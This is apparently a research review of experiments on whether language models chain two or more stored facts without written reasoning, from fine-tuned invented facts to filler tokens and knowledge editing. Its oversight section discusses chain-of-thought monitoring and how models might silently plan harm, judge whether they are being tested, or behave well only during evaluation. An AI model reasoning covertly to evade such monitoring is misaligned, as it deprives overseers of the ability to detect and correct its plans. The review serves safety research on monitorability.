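Guo and colleagues' results suggest that further training matters a lot, because training on 1,000 prompts was enough to change how a 7-billion-weight model handled distractors. Allen-Zhu is more doubtful that brief training after pretraining can add a missing skill, and recommends including simple two-hop examples from early in pretraining. Both could be right if brief training teaches a model to answer one type of question rather than to chain facts in general. Guo and colleagues didn't test new kinds of questions, so their results can't settle this.

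### The order of the facts

Allen-Zhu's prompts give the birth years before the links between people, but the model has to use the links first. This order could matter because a token can't attend to later tokens. If "Ann Bob" comes before "Bob Cal", the model can connect Cal to Ann while processing the second fact. A sequential query shouldn't depend on the order, because it starts from the last position, which can attend to both facts.

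*Masking in Multi-hop QA* (Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2025) tested how document order affects accuracy on questions that need two to four documents from a prompt containing up to 20. The needed documents appeared in the order of the chain, in reverse order, or in their original order, which follows no pattern. When eight Qwen and Llama models had to answer directly, without fine-tuning, neither chain order nor reverse order consistently helped or hurt, and accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

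After fine-tuning on about 20,000 similar questions, all eight models scored 1.0 to 3.7 points higher with the documents in chain order and 1.4 to 4.3 points lower with them in reverse. The training prompts didn't favor chain order, so the models didn't simply learn to expect it.

Order may have mattered so little before fine-tuning because the models were doing little chaining. Huang and colleagues took two-hop questions and removed the document containing the first-hop fact, in cases where Qwen2.5 7B couldn't recall that fact from memory. Before fine-tuning, the model's accuracy fell only from 26% to 21%, so most of its correct answers didn't depend on that document. After fine-tuning, the same removal cut accuracy from 64% to 36%.

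They also gave some of the models two-way attention within the prompt and fine-tuned them again. Accuracy for Qwen2.5 7B rose from 58% with ordinary fine-tuning to 63%, and the order of the documents generally mattered less across the models. This fits Chen and colleagues' theory, in which a transformer with two-way attention needs far fewer layers to follow a long chain because early positions can use information from the end of the prompt.

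In models without fine-tuning, the distance between the needed documents had a clearer effect than their order. Accuracy generally fell as Huang and colleagues inserted more irrelevant documents, up to five, between each pair of needed ones. Fine-tuned models were less sensitive to distance.

The order of all the documents in a prompt can also determine whether a model answers a particular question correctly, even if chain order makes little difference on average. Huang and colleagues shuffled the documents for each question 20 times and ranked the arrangements by how strongly the model's attention focused on any one document. Qwen2.5 7B was almost twice as accurate with the highest-ranked arrangements as with the lowest. Using the model's answer from the highest-ranked arrangement raised accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%. The document containing the answer was usually near the end in those arrangements.

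## Composing two facts taught separately by fine-tuning

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, found that BERT, a transformer that fills in blanks in text, failed to compose stored facts. They trained it from scratch on invented facts, some of which followed from pairs of others. The training text contained all the premises and 90% of the conclusions. They tested it on the other 10% without repeating the premises, so BERT had to rely on its weights.

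BERT correctly completed 99.98% of the facts it had seen in training but only 0.01% of the conclusions it hadn't seen. Random guessing among the 5,000 entities would score about 0.02%. The missing premises alone don't explain the failure, because BERT scored 98% on a rule with one premise, such as inferring that a bird "is able to fly" from the fact that it "can fly".

BERT scored higher on unseen conclusions, peaking at 76%, when Kassner and colleagues sorted the entities into groups of ten whose members all had the same relations. For example, every plane might be faster than every car, and every car faster than every bike. Kassner and colleagues conclude that models can learn two-hop rules if the entities belong to a rich semantic structure. But the groups also allowed a shortcut. The training text still contained 90% of the conclusions, so BERT could learn that about nine of the ten planes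 are faster than a certain bike and infer the same about the tenth, without using any fact about cars.

### Russ, Hay and Showing

Balesni and colleagues tested much more capable models on facts written in ordinary English. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 invented triplets of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birth city, such as Russ, Hay and Showing. The names are odd because each had to be a single token for Llama.

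For 450 of the triplets, the training data included two-hop questions as well as single facts, so that the models could practice composing. For the other 243, it included only the single facts.

| Question type | 450 practice triplets | 243 test triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Each single fact | Used in training | Used in training |
| Two-hop, with written reasoning | Used in training | Saved for the test |
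| Two-hop, answered directly | Used in training | Saved for the test |

With 30 paraphrases of each question, this comes to 68,580 training examples (450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30). The models trained on each example once.

Suppose Russ is in the test group. In training, the model learns from 30 examples that Russ is married to Hay, and from 30 others that Hay was born in Showing. No example mentions both Russ and Showing. The model also sees questions about where other people's spouses were born, some answered with written reasoning and some with only the name of a city. In the test, the model reads 20 examples from the training data and then has to say where Russ's spouse was born.

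All four models recalled the single facts and usually answered the two-hop questions correctly when they could write out the steps. GPT-4o did worse at this than GPT-4o-mini, which Balesni and colleagues suggest may be a side effect of OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

When the models had to name the city directly, they did no better than chance. If each of the 243 test triplets has its own city, guessing would be right about 0.4% of the time.

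Accuracy could hide partial success. A model might raise the probability of Showing from 0.4% to 5% and still prefer another city. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss, which falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability:

loss = −ln p(correct city)

A model that divides its probability evenly among 243 cities has a loss of about 5.5 on the correct one. The loss falls to about 3.0 if the model gives the correct city a 5% probability, and to 0 if it is certain. For Llama and Qwen, Balesni and colleagues compared the loss on the correct city with the loss on a city taken at random from another test question. The two losses stayed nearly equal throughout training, so learning both facts about Russ and Hay made the correct city, Showing, hardly more likely than an unrelated one.

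The models didn't learn to compose facts without written reasoning, even though 13,500 of the practice questions (450 × 30) had direct answers. Balesni and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama, leaving out either the practice with written reasoning or all of the two-hop practice. Llama still learned the single facts but did much worse at answering with written reasoning. Its direct answers stayed at chance in every version.

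One reason may be that a model can learn the practice answers just by memorizing which city goes with each of the 450 people, without composing any facts. BERT had similarly completed almost every conclusion that appeared in its training text but almost none of the others. Balesni and colleagues tried storing the first fact in earlier layers than the second, but this didn't help either.

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, the first version of the paper, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) named the failure after the reversal curse. In both cases, a model learns a fact but can't use it in a way the training data didn't demonstrate.

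### Facts that appear in the same document

Balesni and colleagues then changed the training data so that the two facts in each triplet always appeared together. For example, the answer to a training question about Russ was that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. Separately, without any fine-tuning, they put the facts in Llama's prompt among ten distractor triplets.

In both cases, Llama answered some two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. It had answered none correctly when it learned the same facts from separate documents, so putting two facts in one document makes a large difference.

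But the model may be doing one lookup instead of two. When it learns to predict "Showing" in the combined document, the earlier text includes both "Russ" and "Hay", so training can strengthen a direct link from Russ to Showing. In the test, the model could use that link without recalling Hay. The link can't form when the facts are in separate documents, because "Russ" never comes before "Showing".

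Balesni and colleagues propose this explanation themselves. They add that the link can form only if the city comes after Russ in the document, because of the reversal curse. Their combined documents always gave the facts in that order.

They also separated the two facts with details about the couple, such as their heights and their love of climbing, but this made little difference to Llama's accuracy. This is what we would expect from a direct link, because Showing is still the only city in the document.

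Adding other couples to each document was more disruptive. When each document listed the marriages of four people and then the birthplaces of all four spouses, Llama's accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten extra couples instead of three, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss was still slightly lower than for random answers.

Balesni and colleagues take the better loss as a sign that the model still learned some two-hop reasoning, but a direct association between Russ and the cities in Russ's training document could also explain it. With four cities in the document, a model that associates Russ equally with each will choose the right one a quarter of the time, far more often than if it guessed among all the cities in the test. With 11 cities, a weak association with all of them could improve the loss without making the right city the model's first choice. A better test would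 compare Llama's accuracy with that of guessing among the cities in Russ's training document.

When the facts are in the prompt, training can't have created a direct link, because the model has never seen them before.

### Biomedical and academic facts

Fine-tuned models can also fail to chain facts about real things. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on facts from one biomedical and one academic database. Before fine-tuning, the models could answer only about 4% to 6% of the single-fact questions, so nearly all the facts were new to them.

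In one example of what Dai and colleagues call chaining, the training questions are which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3) and which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). The test question is which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo.

They tested a second kind of question, called intersection. The models learned that the protein ALB is a carrier for the drug acitretin and for propiolactone, and then had to name a carrier for both. The training data also included irrelevant facts, such as a side effect of acitretin.

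Each model learned 1,000 facts in 50 passes through the data, with no two-hop practice. The ranges below cover all six models.

| Question type | Biomedical facts | Academic facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 99–100% | 97–99% |
| Chaining | 8–18% | 5–8% |
| Intersection | 77–87% | 93–98% |

The chaining scores are above zero, unlike Llama's score on the invented couples, but the models may not have composed any of the facts. Many genes are expressed in the embryo, and several drugs may target them. Dai and colleagues accepted any answer that was correct according to the training facts, which makes a lucky guess more likely. The models may also have known something about these genes and drugs from pretraining.

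Intersection questions are easier partly because the question names both acitretin and propiolactone, so the model doesn't have to recall one answer to look up the next. It may not need both facts, since it learned ALB as the answer for acitretin and can often get the intersection question right by repeating that answer. High scores on these questions are therefore weak evidence that a model can combine stored facts.

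Larger models did slightly better at chaining biomedical facts, with Llama's accuracy rising from 10% at 1 billion weights to 18% at 8 billion. Llama did not improve with size on academic facts. Longer training didn't help much either. Two Qwen models memorized more than 95% of the academic facts within 16 passes, but their chaining accuracy was still about 5% after 50 passes.

Part of the failure remains even when models write out their reasoning instead of composing the facts latently. When Dai and colleagues asked three Qwen models to write out two reasoning steps, chaining accuracy rose to between 13% and 39%, still far below the models' near-perfect recall of single facts. On intersection questions, written reasoning made the models less accurate.

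By contrast, the four models that learned about Russ and Hay did well with written reasoning. The training data probably explains much of the difference. Dai and colleagues trained their models only to give short answers to single-fact questions, and Llama also became much worse at written reasoning when Balesni and colleagues removed written reasoning from the practice questions. Format also matters, because Dai and colleagues marked a response wrong if it didn't label its final answer as instructed. Their chaining scores therefore reflect both the difficulty of composing facts internally and a more general difficulty in using newly learned facts.

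### The delay between learning and using a fact

Dai and colleagues also measured how much extra training a model needs before it can chain facts it has already memorized. For each of 100 chaining questions, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of each of four models on only the facts needed for that question. Each copy made 30 passes through those facts.

They tried both full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's weights, and LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

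| Training method | Passes needed to memorize the facts | Passes needed to answer the chained question | Final chaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 10–11 | 15–17 | 30–33% |
| All weights | 2–3 | 4–8 | 30–61% |

The third column includes only the questions that a model learned to answer reliably, which Dai and colleagues define as giving the correct answer after ten passes in a row. Training lasted 30 passes, so a model that started answering correctly later than the 21st pass would count as a failure. Some failures may therefore be longer delays. But the academic results give little reason to think more training would solve the problem when a model learns many facts at once.

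Chaining accuracy is much higher here than when the models learned 1,000 facts together. This may be because there are fewer answers to choose from. A model trained repeatedly on only two facts has practiced only two answers, IGFBP3 and mecasermin, and could answer correctly by picking the one that is a drug.

Another test is consistent with this explanation. Dai and colleagues trained a Qwen model on between 10 and 10,000 facts. With ten facts, it answered two of the five chaining questions correctly. With 100 or more, its accuracy never exceeded 18%, although it memorized at least 98% of the facts. If the higher scores come from having few possible answers, the delay may partly measure how long a model takes to start giving a practiced answer to a new question.

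### Whether fine-tuned facts are a fair test

The main objection to these experiments is still that models may store fine-tuned facts differently from pretrained ones. Greenblatt notes in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* that models seem to be much worse at composing fine-tuned synthetic facts.

Balesni and colleagues give two replies. The first is that the 30 paraphrases taught the models the facts themselves, rather than particular sentences. The models' success when they reason in writing supports this. But a model reasoning in writing never has to chain two recalled facts internally, so this success doesn't show that it stored the facts in a form that would let it.

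Their second reply is that the reversal curse affects facts from pretraining as well as fine-tuned ones, which suggests that models represent the two similarly. This evidence is also limited, because two kinds of memory can share one weakness but differ in other ways.

Kassner and colleagues taught BERT the invented facts during pretraining, and it still failed to compose them, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause of the failure. Karmim and colleagues' models, also trained from scratch, failed too. But these models are much smaller than commercial ones, and their training data is far less varied.

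Another possibility is that the models learned too little about the bridge entity. Hay appears in only two facts, and BERT did better when its entities belonged to groups with many shared relations. But Dai and colleagues used real genes, drugs and academic papers, some of which probably appeared in the pretraining data, and chaining accuracy was still low. If learning more about the bridge entity helps, these models hadn't learned enough.

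In 2024, Balesni and colleagues took their experiment as evidence that language models lack a general ability to compose facts without written reasoning. They withdrew that conclusion in the 2025 version of their paper, after finding that models could sometimes combine a fine-tuned fact with one from pretraining. Without written reasoning, however, models still almost never combine two facts that were fine-tuned separately.

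## Composing two facts learned in pretraining

Models do better at composing facts from pretraining than facts from fine-tuning, but some of that success comes from questions that models can answer without composing facts. Suppose a model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The first hop gives 1984 and the second gives the United States. A model could skip both hops because many documents mention Johansson together with the United States. It could also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

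### The first measurements

In a 2024 study, Yang and colleagues looked inside three Llama 2 models for signs of each hop instead of scoring the models' answers. They used 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is".

They tested the first hop by changing the song in the prompt. If the model identifies the singer, its hidden state should represent Stevie Wonder more strongly when the prompt mentions "Superstition" than when it mentions "Thriller".

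To test the second hop, they moved the hidden state x slightly in the direction that most increases R, the score for recalling Stevie Wonder:

x(α) = x + α∇R(x)

They then checked whether this brought the model's answer closer to its answer for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The measure of closeness was

C = −½H(p₁, p₂) − ½H(p₂, p₁)

where p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities for the next token after the one-hop and two-hop prompts, and H is cross-entropy, which is high when the two disagree. If C rises with α, the model is making some use of the bridge entity.

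The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at the best layer. Chance is 50% for both.

| Llama 2 model | First hop | Second hop |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 71% | 64% |
| 13 billion | 72% | 65% |
| 70 billion | 78% | 61% |

The first hop improved with model size, while the second hardly changed. Yang and colleagues suggested that this could explain why Press and colleagues found that the compositionality gap did not narrow in larger GPT-3 models. Both results are now mainly of historical interest, since Khandelwal and Pavlick later found a much smaller gap in the largest Llama 3 model than in the smallest.

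The evidence for a complete two-hop route was also modest. In the smallest model, up to 46% of prompts passed both tests. If the tests were unrelated, about 45% would pass both (0.71 × 0.64), so recalling the singer seems to have made little difference to whether the model used it. Some types of prompt did much better than average. When asked for the president of the country with a given national anthem, all three models passed each test more than 80% of the time.

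### Excluding shortcuts

The Olympics question comes from a second study that Sohee Yang led later in 2024, which did score answers. The researchers searched large collections of pretraining text and excluded questions whose first and last items appeared in the same document. They also removed cases where a model could guess the answer from part of the question. For the remaining two-hop questions, they counted how often a model answered correctly when it knew both single facts.

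The best models composed about 80% of the facts when the bridge entity was a country but only about 5% when it was a year. The hidden states also contained the bridge entity more often for the types of question that models answered well, so some of the failures probably begin at the first hop. Models may do better with countries than years because a great deal of text is about countries, while few sentences have a year as their subject. A model would then get much more practice at looking up facts about France than about 1984.

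Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers had to search other collections and may have missed some shortcuts.

### A two-step route beside a shortcut

Excluding questions with shortcuts can also hide real composition, because a model may use a shortcut and compose the facts at the same time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Sohee Yang's second study would have discarded this question because Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents.

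Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement for Haiku's feed-forward layers out of 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features influence each other and the answer. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that favor naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut to "Austin" that doesn't go through the Texas features.

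Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested its predictions on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had relied only on a remembered link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not have changed the answer.

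This is strong evidence that Haiku can use a two-step route, but it doesn't show how much the shortcut normally contributes. The evidence also comes from a single, very easy question. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those successes.

### Chains that run through a number

Greenblatt's questions use a number to connect unrelated facts, which makes shortcuts unlikely. One asks for the state flower of the US state that was Nth to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod. Few documents, if any, are likely to connect Pushkin with goldenrod. Greenblatt also avoided using the same kind of fact twice in a question.

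The table shows accuracy without written reasoning. In the filler columns, the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions, even under the conditions where it did best. Guessing can score up to 5%, so GPT-4 showed no sign of composing three facts.

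At four hops, every model scored at or near chance. If Gemini kept 60% of its accuracy with each extra hop, it would score 36% on three hops and about 22% on four. Its three-hop score is close to that prediction, but its four-hop score is much lower.

The difference between Gemini and Opus 4 may have more to do with how well they recall the facts than with how well they chain them. On a set of two-hop questions limited to better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% while Gemini fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively attributes the original gap to Gemini being much better at recalling award winners, who feature in many of the original questions.

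Another of Greenblatt's tests suggests that models struggle more with lookups in sequence than with using several facts at once. In 2023 Leo Gao predicted that models would still have trouble composing facts without written reasoning, and proposed two questions to test this by 2026. One asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Leonhard Euler died. A model can look up both numbers at the same time and then add them. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 got it right in all 128 attempts.

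Gao's harder question is which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The model needs the sum before it can look up the element. Gemini answered correctly 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did. On larger sets of similar questions, Gemini scored 89% when the answer was the sum and 36% when it had to name the element. Opus 4.5, with the question repeated five times, scored 86% on the sums and 7% on the elements.

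Gemini may have done some hidden reasoning, but Greenblatt thinks there is a bit less than a 10% chance that this greatly inflated its scores. Such reasoning should also have helped with four-hop questions, but Gemini did badly on those. Greenblatt also limited replies to 20 tokens, which would leave little room for reasoning, and raising the limit hardly changed the results. The unusual setup may even have lowered Gemini's scores.

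### Why filler helps

Filler gives the model more positions where it can work in parallel after reading the whole question. It doesn't add layers the model can use in sequence, because information can't return to an earlier layer when it moves to a later token. Repeating the question also adds positions, which may be why Greenblatt found that it helps about as much as filler.

Models released before 2024 got no benefit from filler. In an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt found that filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on math problems from 45% to 51%.

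Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied the effect in two models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Some of their questions have two hops. For example, the model has to recall the capital of the Indian state of Haryana and give the last letter of that city's name. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on these two-hop questions from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. These scores are hard to compare with Greenblatt's because there are only 26 possible answers and many names share an ending.

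Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question.

To see what those positions contain, Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek for the sum of two elements' atomic numbers and applied the logit lens to a row of dots. The first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so it had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

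They then tested whether the answer depends on what the dots hold by replacing the information that attention reads there with information from a question with a different first number. The answer to that other question typically rose from 88th to 18th in the model's ranking of possible answers. Replacing the information at only the 12 positions where the first number was easiest to read produced 93% of this effect.

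The model therefore uses these positions, but not only these. In a simpler test with one recalled fact, replacing the information at the dots made the model give the other question's answer only 13% of the time. Brauer and colleagues ran these replacements on sums and equations, so it is less certain how filler helps with a chain of stored facts.

### Models from later in 2026

There appear to be no published scores on Greenblatt's questions for models released later in 2026. The closest evidence is the informal comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. One question asks for a famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain in sake (rice, so Richard Feynman). Astra was right in all 20 attempts and Sol in none.

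The comparison estimates that Astra can handle about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. Astra may skip steps on some questions, although the author thinks this is unlikely for most. The 24 questions are also too few and too varied to compare directly with Greenblatt's.

Astra's design may explain part of the improvement. The author describes it as a looped transformer, which runs its hidden states through the same layers more than once. A fact the model recalls in late layers during one loop could then be available to early layers in the next. If looping explains Astra's success, the result is weak evidence of how well ordinary transformers can chain stored facts.

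### What it means for oversight

AI developers can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning for signs that it is planning something harmful. This works only if the model can't form such a plan without writing down its reasoning. Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions partly for this reason. If models can't combine even two facts without writing out the steps, they probably can't work out a complicated harmful plan without doing so either.

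The newer results undermine the simplest form of this argument, because the strongest models can often chain two stored facts, and sometimes three or more, without writing out the steps. They still fail on longer chains that they could solve in writing, so written reasoning should reveal more about long plans than about short decisions. But the chains that models can manage without writing are getting longer, so developers can't assume today's limit will last.

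Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured this trend on 43 sets of tasks, including math, coding and questions about scheming. They estimated how long a person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time without written reasoning. This time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5. For frontier models, it has doubled roughly every year since 2019, although the data are consistent with a doubling time anywhere from about six months to two years.

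Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough to decide whether to obey an instruction or to judge whether a situation looks like a test, but they doubt it is enough for complex long-term planning. Their trend reaches about 25 minutes in 2030, but early indications suggest GPT-6 Astra is already at 30 minutes. They stress that they measured what models could do silently, and that models often write out reasoning when they don't need to.

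Two-hop trivia may be a poor test of this danger. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model trying to exploit a flaw in its training, or to behave well only during an evaluation, might find most of the relevant facts in its prompt or recall them very easily. Models chain facts from the prompt much better than stored ones, so a model that fails at two-hop trivia could still reason about its evaluation without writing that reasoning out. Balesni and colleagues recommend testing the monitoring directly, by having models attempt harmful tasks while another model reads their reasoning.

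Developers may also be able to detect some reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Brauer and colleagues collected the words that the logit lens found at the filler positions and showed them to Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the original question. For letter questions that DeepSeek and Kimi had answered correctly, Sonnet's top two guesses included the unnamed city or element at least 90% of the time. This method requires access to the model's hidden states. Neither model was trying to conceal anything, and an intention to deceive could be harder to find because it may not correspond to any single word.

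## Composing a fine-tuned fact with a pretrained one

A model that can't chain two fine-tuned facts can sometimes chain a fine-tuned fact with one from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues showed this with fine-tuned facts that link invented people to real things. For example, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that language. The model had to recall Scala from fine-tuning and its creator, Martin Odersky, from pretraining.

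They made 17 sets of about 20 such facts and fine-tuned Llama separately on each set, with no two-hop questions in the training data. The test had 63 types of question about the real things, such as who created a language or what year it was released.

Llama recalled the fine-tuned facts more than 99% of the time. When a question named the real entity, it gave the right property about 65% of the time. It therefore had both facts for about 64% of the two-hop questions (0.99 × 0.65). Without written reasoning, it answered about 20% of all the two-hop questions correctly, or 31% of those for which it had both facts. On the invented couples, such as Russ and Hay, it had scored at chance.

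Some of the 20% must be lucky guesses. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) reran the experiment with 18 sets and tested the models before fine-tuning, when they had no information about the invented people.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | When the question names the real thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8% | 17% | 67% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9% | 11% | 66% |

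Fine-tuning gained Llama 9 of a possible 59 percentage points, or about 15%. Qwen gained 2 of 57, which is hardly evidence of composition.

Llama's loss is better evidence that its success is real. Balesni and colleagues found that the loss was much lower on correct answers than on answers shuffled among the test questions. If Llama had learned only which languages were in the set, its loss should have been no lower for Odersky than for the creator of any other language on the list.

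This result rules out two simple explanations of the failure with invented couples: that models cannot compose stored facts without written reasoning, and that fine-tuning only teaches a model to repeat a fact. Under either explanation, Llama should have failed to get from Scala to Odersky.

The failure also seems too severe to be the same difficulty occurring twice. If one new fact cuts success to 31%, a second with the same proportional effect would leave about 10%, far above the 0.4% expected from guessing. Balesni and colleagues found that differences in learning rate, number of passes and paraphrasing didn't account for the contrast, which they leave unexplained.

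Success varied greatly with the type of entity, and some pretrained facts may be easier to build on than others. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support further inferences, from "inert" ones, which a model can only recall. How easily a linear function could read a fact from the model before fine-tuning was a better predictor of whether the fact was active than how well the model recalled it. But the inferences tested were statistical and need not hold in every case, so this finding may not apply to two-hop questions.

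### Where a new fact has to be stored

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied how a model gets from a new fact to its consequences. Suppose a model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and must then complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". In their account, "informative" components store the new fact as changes to their weights. "Upstream" components process John Doe's name so that it retrieves Tokyo from them, and "downstream" components turn Tokyo into Japanese. Fine-tuning needs to change only the informative components, because the upstream and downstream components, which they call extractive structures, already exist from pretraining.

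A component here is one attention head or feed-forward layer, working at one token. To find out what each does, Feng and colleagues compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

informative score = R(original model with this component's new weights) − R(original model)

downstream score = R(original model with this component's output recomputed from its new input) − R(original model)

R is the log probability of the first token of the right answer. In the second formula, the component keeps its original weights but gets its input from the fine-tuned model. A high score therefore means that the component could already use this kind of information before fine-tuning. The upstream score measures how much more a component's output helps once the later layers have their new weights.

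They applied this to OLMo 7B, a model with 32 layers, using two sets of 20 facts. One set linked people to cities, as in the John Doe example, so the new fact was the first hop. In the other set, the new fact was the second hop. For example, the model learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and then had to name the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple.

When the fine-tuned fact was the first hop, the model relied mainly on feed-forward layers among the first 24, at the tokens of the person's name. When it was the second hop, the model relied on the last eight layers, at the end of the prompt. This fits the fixed order in which the layers run. The model needs John Doe's city early enough to look up its language afterward, and it can look up Tokyo's mayor only after working out that the temple is in Tokyo.

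Feng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning only some of the layers. The table shows the average rank of the right answer among 20 options, where 0 is the best rank and random guessing would average 9.5.

| Layers fine-tuned | New fact is the first hop | New fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| Last 8 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 9.3 | 9.5 |

The model learned the new facts perfectly no matter which layers were trained. Two models can therefore state a fact equally well even though only one can use it as a first hop.

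Ordinary fine-tuning seems to store a fact in both the earlier and later layers. When Feng and colleagues trained all the layers and then restored the original weights in the last eight, the model could still use new facts as first hops but mostly lost the ability to use them as second hops. Restoring the first 24 layers had the opposite effect.

Small transformers trained only on questions about invented people also seem to store facts twice. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) estimated how much information such models hold, and the estimates for two-hop questions fit best if the models learn each fact separately for each hop.

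The layer results also raise a question about Balesni and colleagues' failed attempt to store the first invented fact in earlier layers than the second. They put the second fact in layers 12 to 24 of Llama's 32, which would have been too early for most second hops in OLMo. Llama may divide its layers differently, but the attempt doesn't show that storing facts in the right order is useless.

Feng and colleagues' results are much stronger than the 20% on questions like Nadia's, partly because ranking 20 listed answers is easier than producing the right one. They also used only 20 names and 20 cities, with one wording for each kind of fact and question. Balesni and colleagues built their 17 sets because they thought a single type of entity was too narrow to support general conclusions.

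With a learning rate about three times higher, OLMo still learned the facts but was much worse at drawing consequences from them. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models showed the same general pattern more weakly, and they had more trouble when the new fact was the second hop.

### How models learn to use new facts

Feng and colleagues think that models develop extractive structures when they read a consequence of a fact they already know. Suppose a model knows which city someone lives in and then reads what language people speak there. It could memorize the new sentence, but it could also learn to infer the language from the stored city, which would then work for other people too.

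The experiment used two invented verbs, "dax" and "wug", and assigned each city a random animal. If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". OLMo was trained on both kinds of sentence for 80 people. It was then trained on only the "dax" sentences for 20 others and tested on inferring their animals.

The model did much better when training presented the facts before their consequences, or mixed the two, than when the consequences came first. The order mattered even though the model learned all the training sentences in every case. The model that saw the consequences first still improved a little on the new people, and Feng and colleagues can't explain this improvement.

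They also tested what the model had gained from studying the consequences by adding the weight change from that stage of training to a copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same 80 people. The average rank of the animal that matched each person's new city improved from 9.1 to 1.1. As a control, they added the weight change from training on the consequences without the facts, and the rank was 8.4. The model had therefore learned a reusable way to get from cities to animals. The original pairings also partly carried over to the copy, so the model had memorized some of them too.

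In this experiment, the model learned both the link between John Doe and Tokyo and the link between Tokyo and tigers during fine-tuning. It can therefore combine two fine-tuned associations, at least well enough to rank the answers. Unlike with the invented couples, the model had practice using the bridge entity. Each city served as the bridge for about four people in the training data, whereas no training question used Hay as a bridge. Pretraining may provide such practice for real things such as Tokyo and Scala, which would explain why Llama could answer some questions about Nadia but none about Russ.

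If this is right, training on similar questions about other entities may not be enough. Training on such questions about 450 other couples did not help Llama with Russ. Zhao et al. also found in *From Style to Facts* that models struggle to use fine-tuned facts in multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar examples.

A real bridge entity doesn't guarantee that a model can chain two facts. Dai and colleagues' models mostly failed to chain facts about real genes, drugs and academic papers, possibly because pretraining gave them little practice with such obscure entities. This explanation is untested, since no experiment has varied practice with the bridge entity while keeping everything else the same.

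### Overwriting a fact in the middle of a chain

Knowledge editing is another way to combine new and old facts. It overwrites a fact in a model's weights and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. If the edit works fully, the model's answers to questions that depend on that fact should also change.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests this with chains of two to four Wikidata facts. It keeps only chains whose single facts GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could recall, and replaces one or more facts in each chain with false ones. In one example, the creator of *WALL-E* changes from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, and the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, moves to Beijing. The model then has to say where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. Each chain has three wordings of the question, and the model gets credit if it answers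 any of them correctly.

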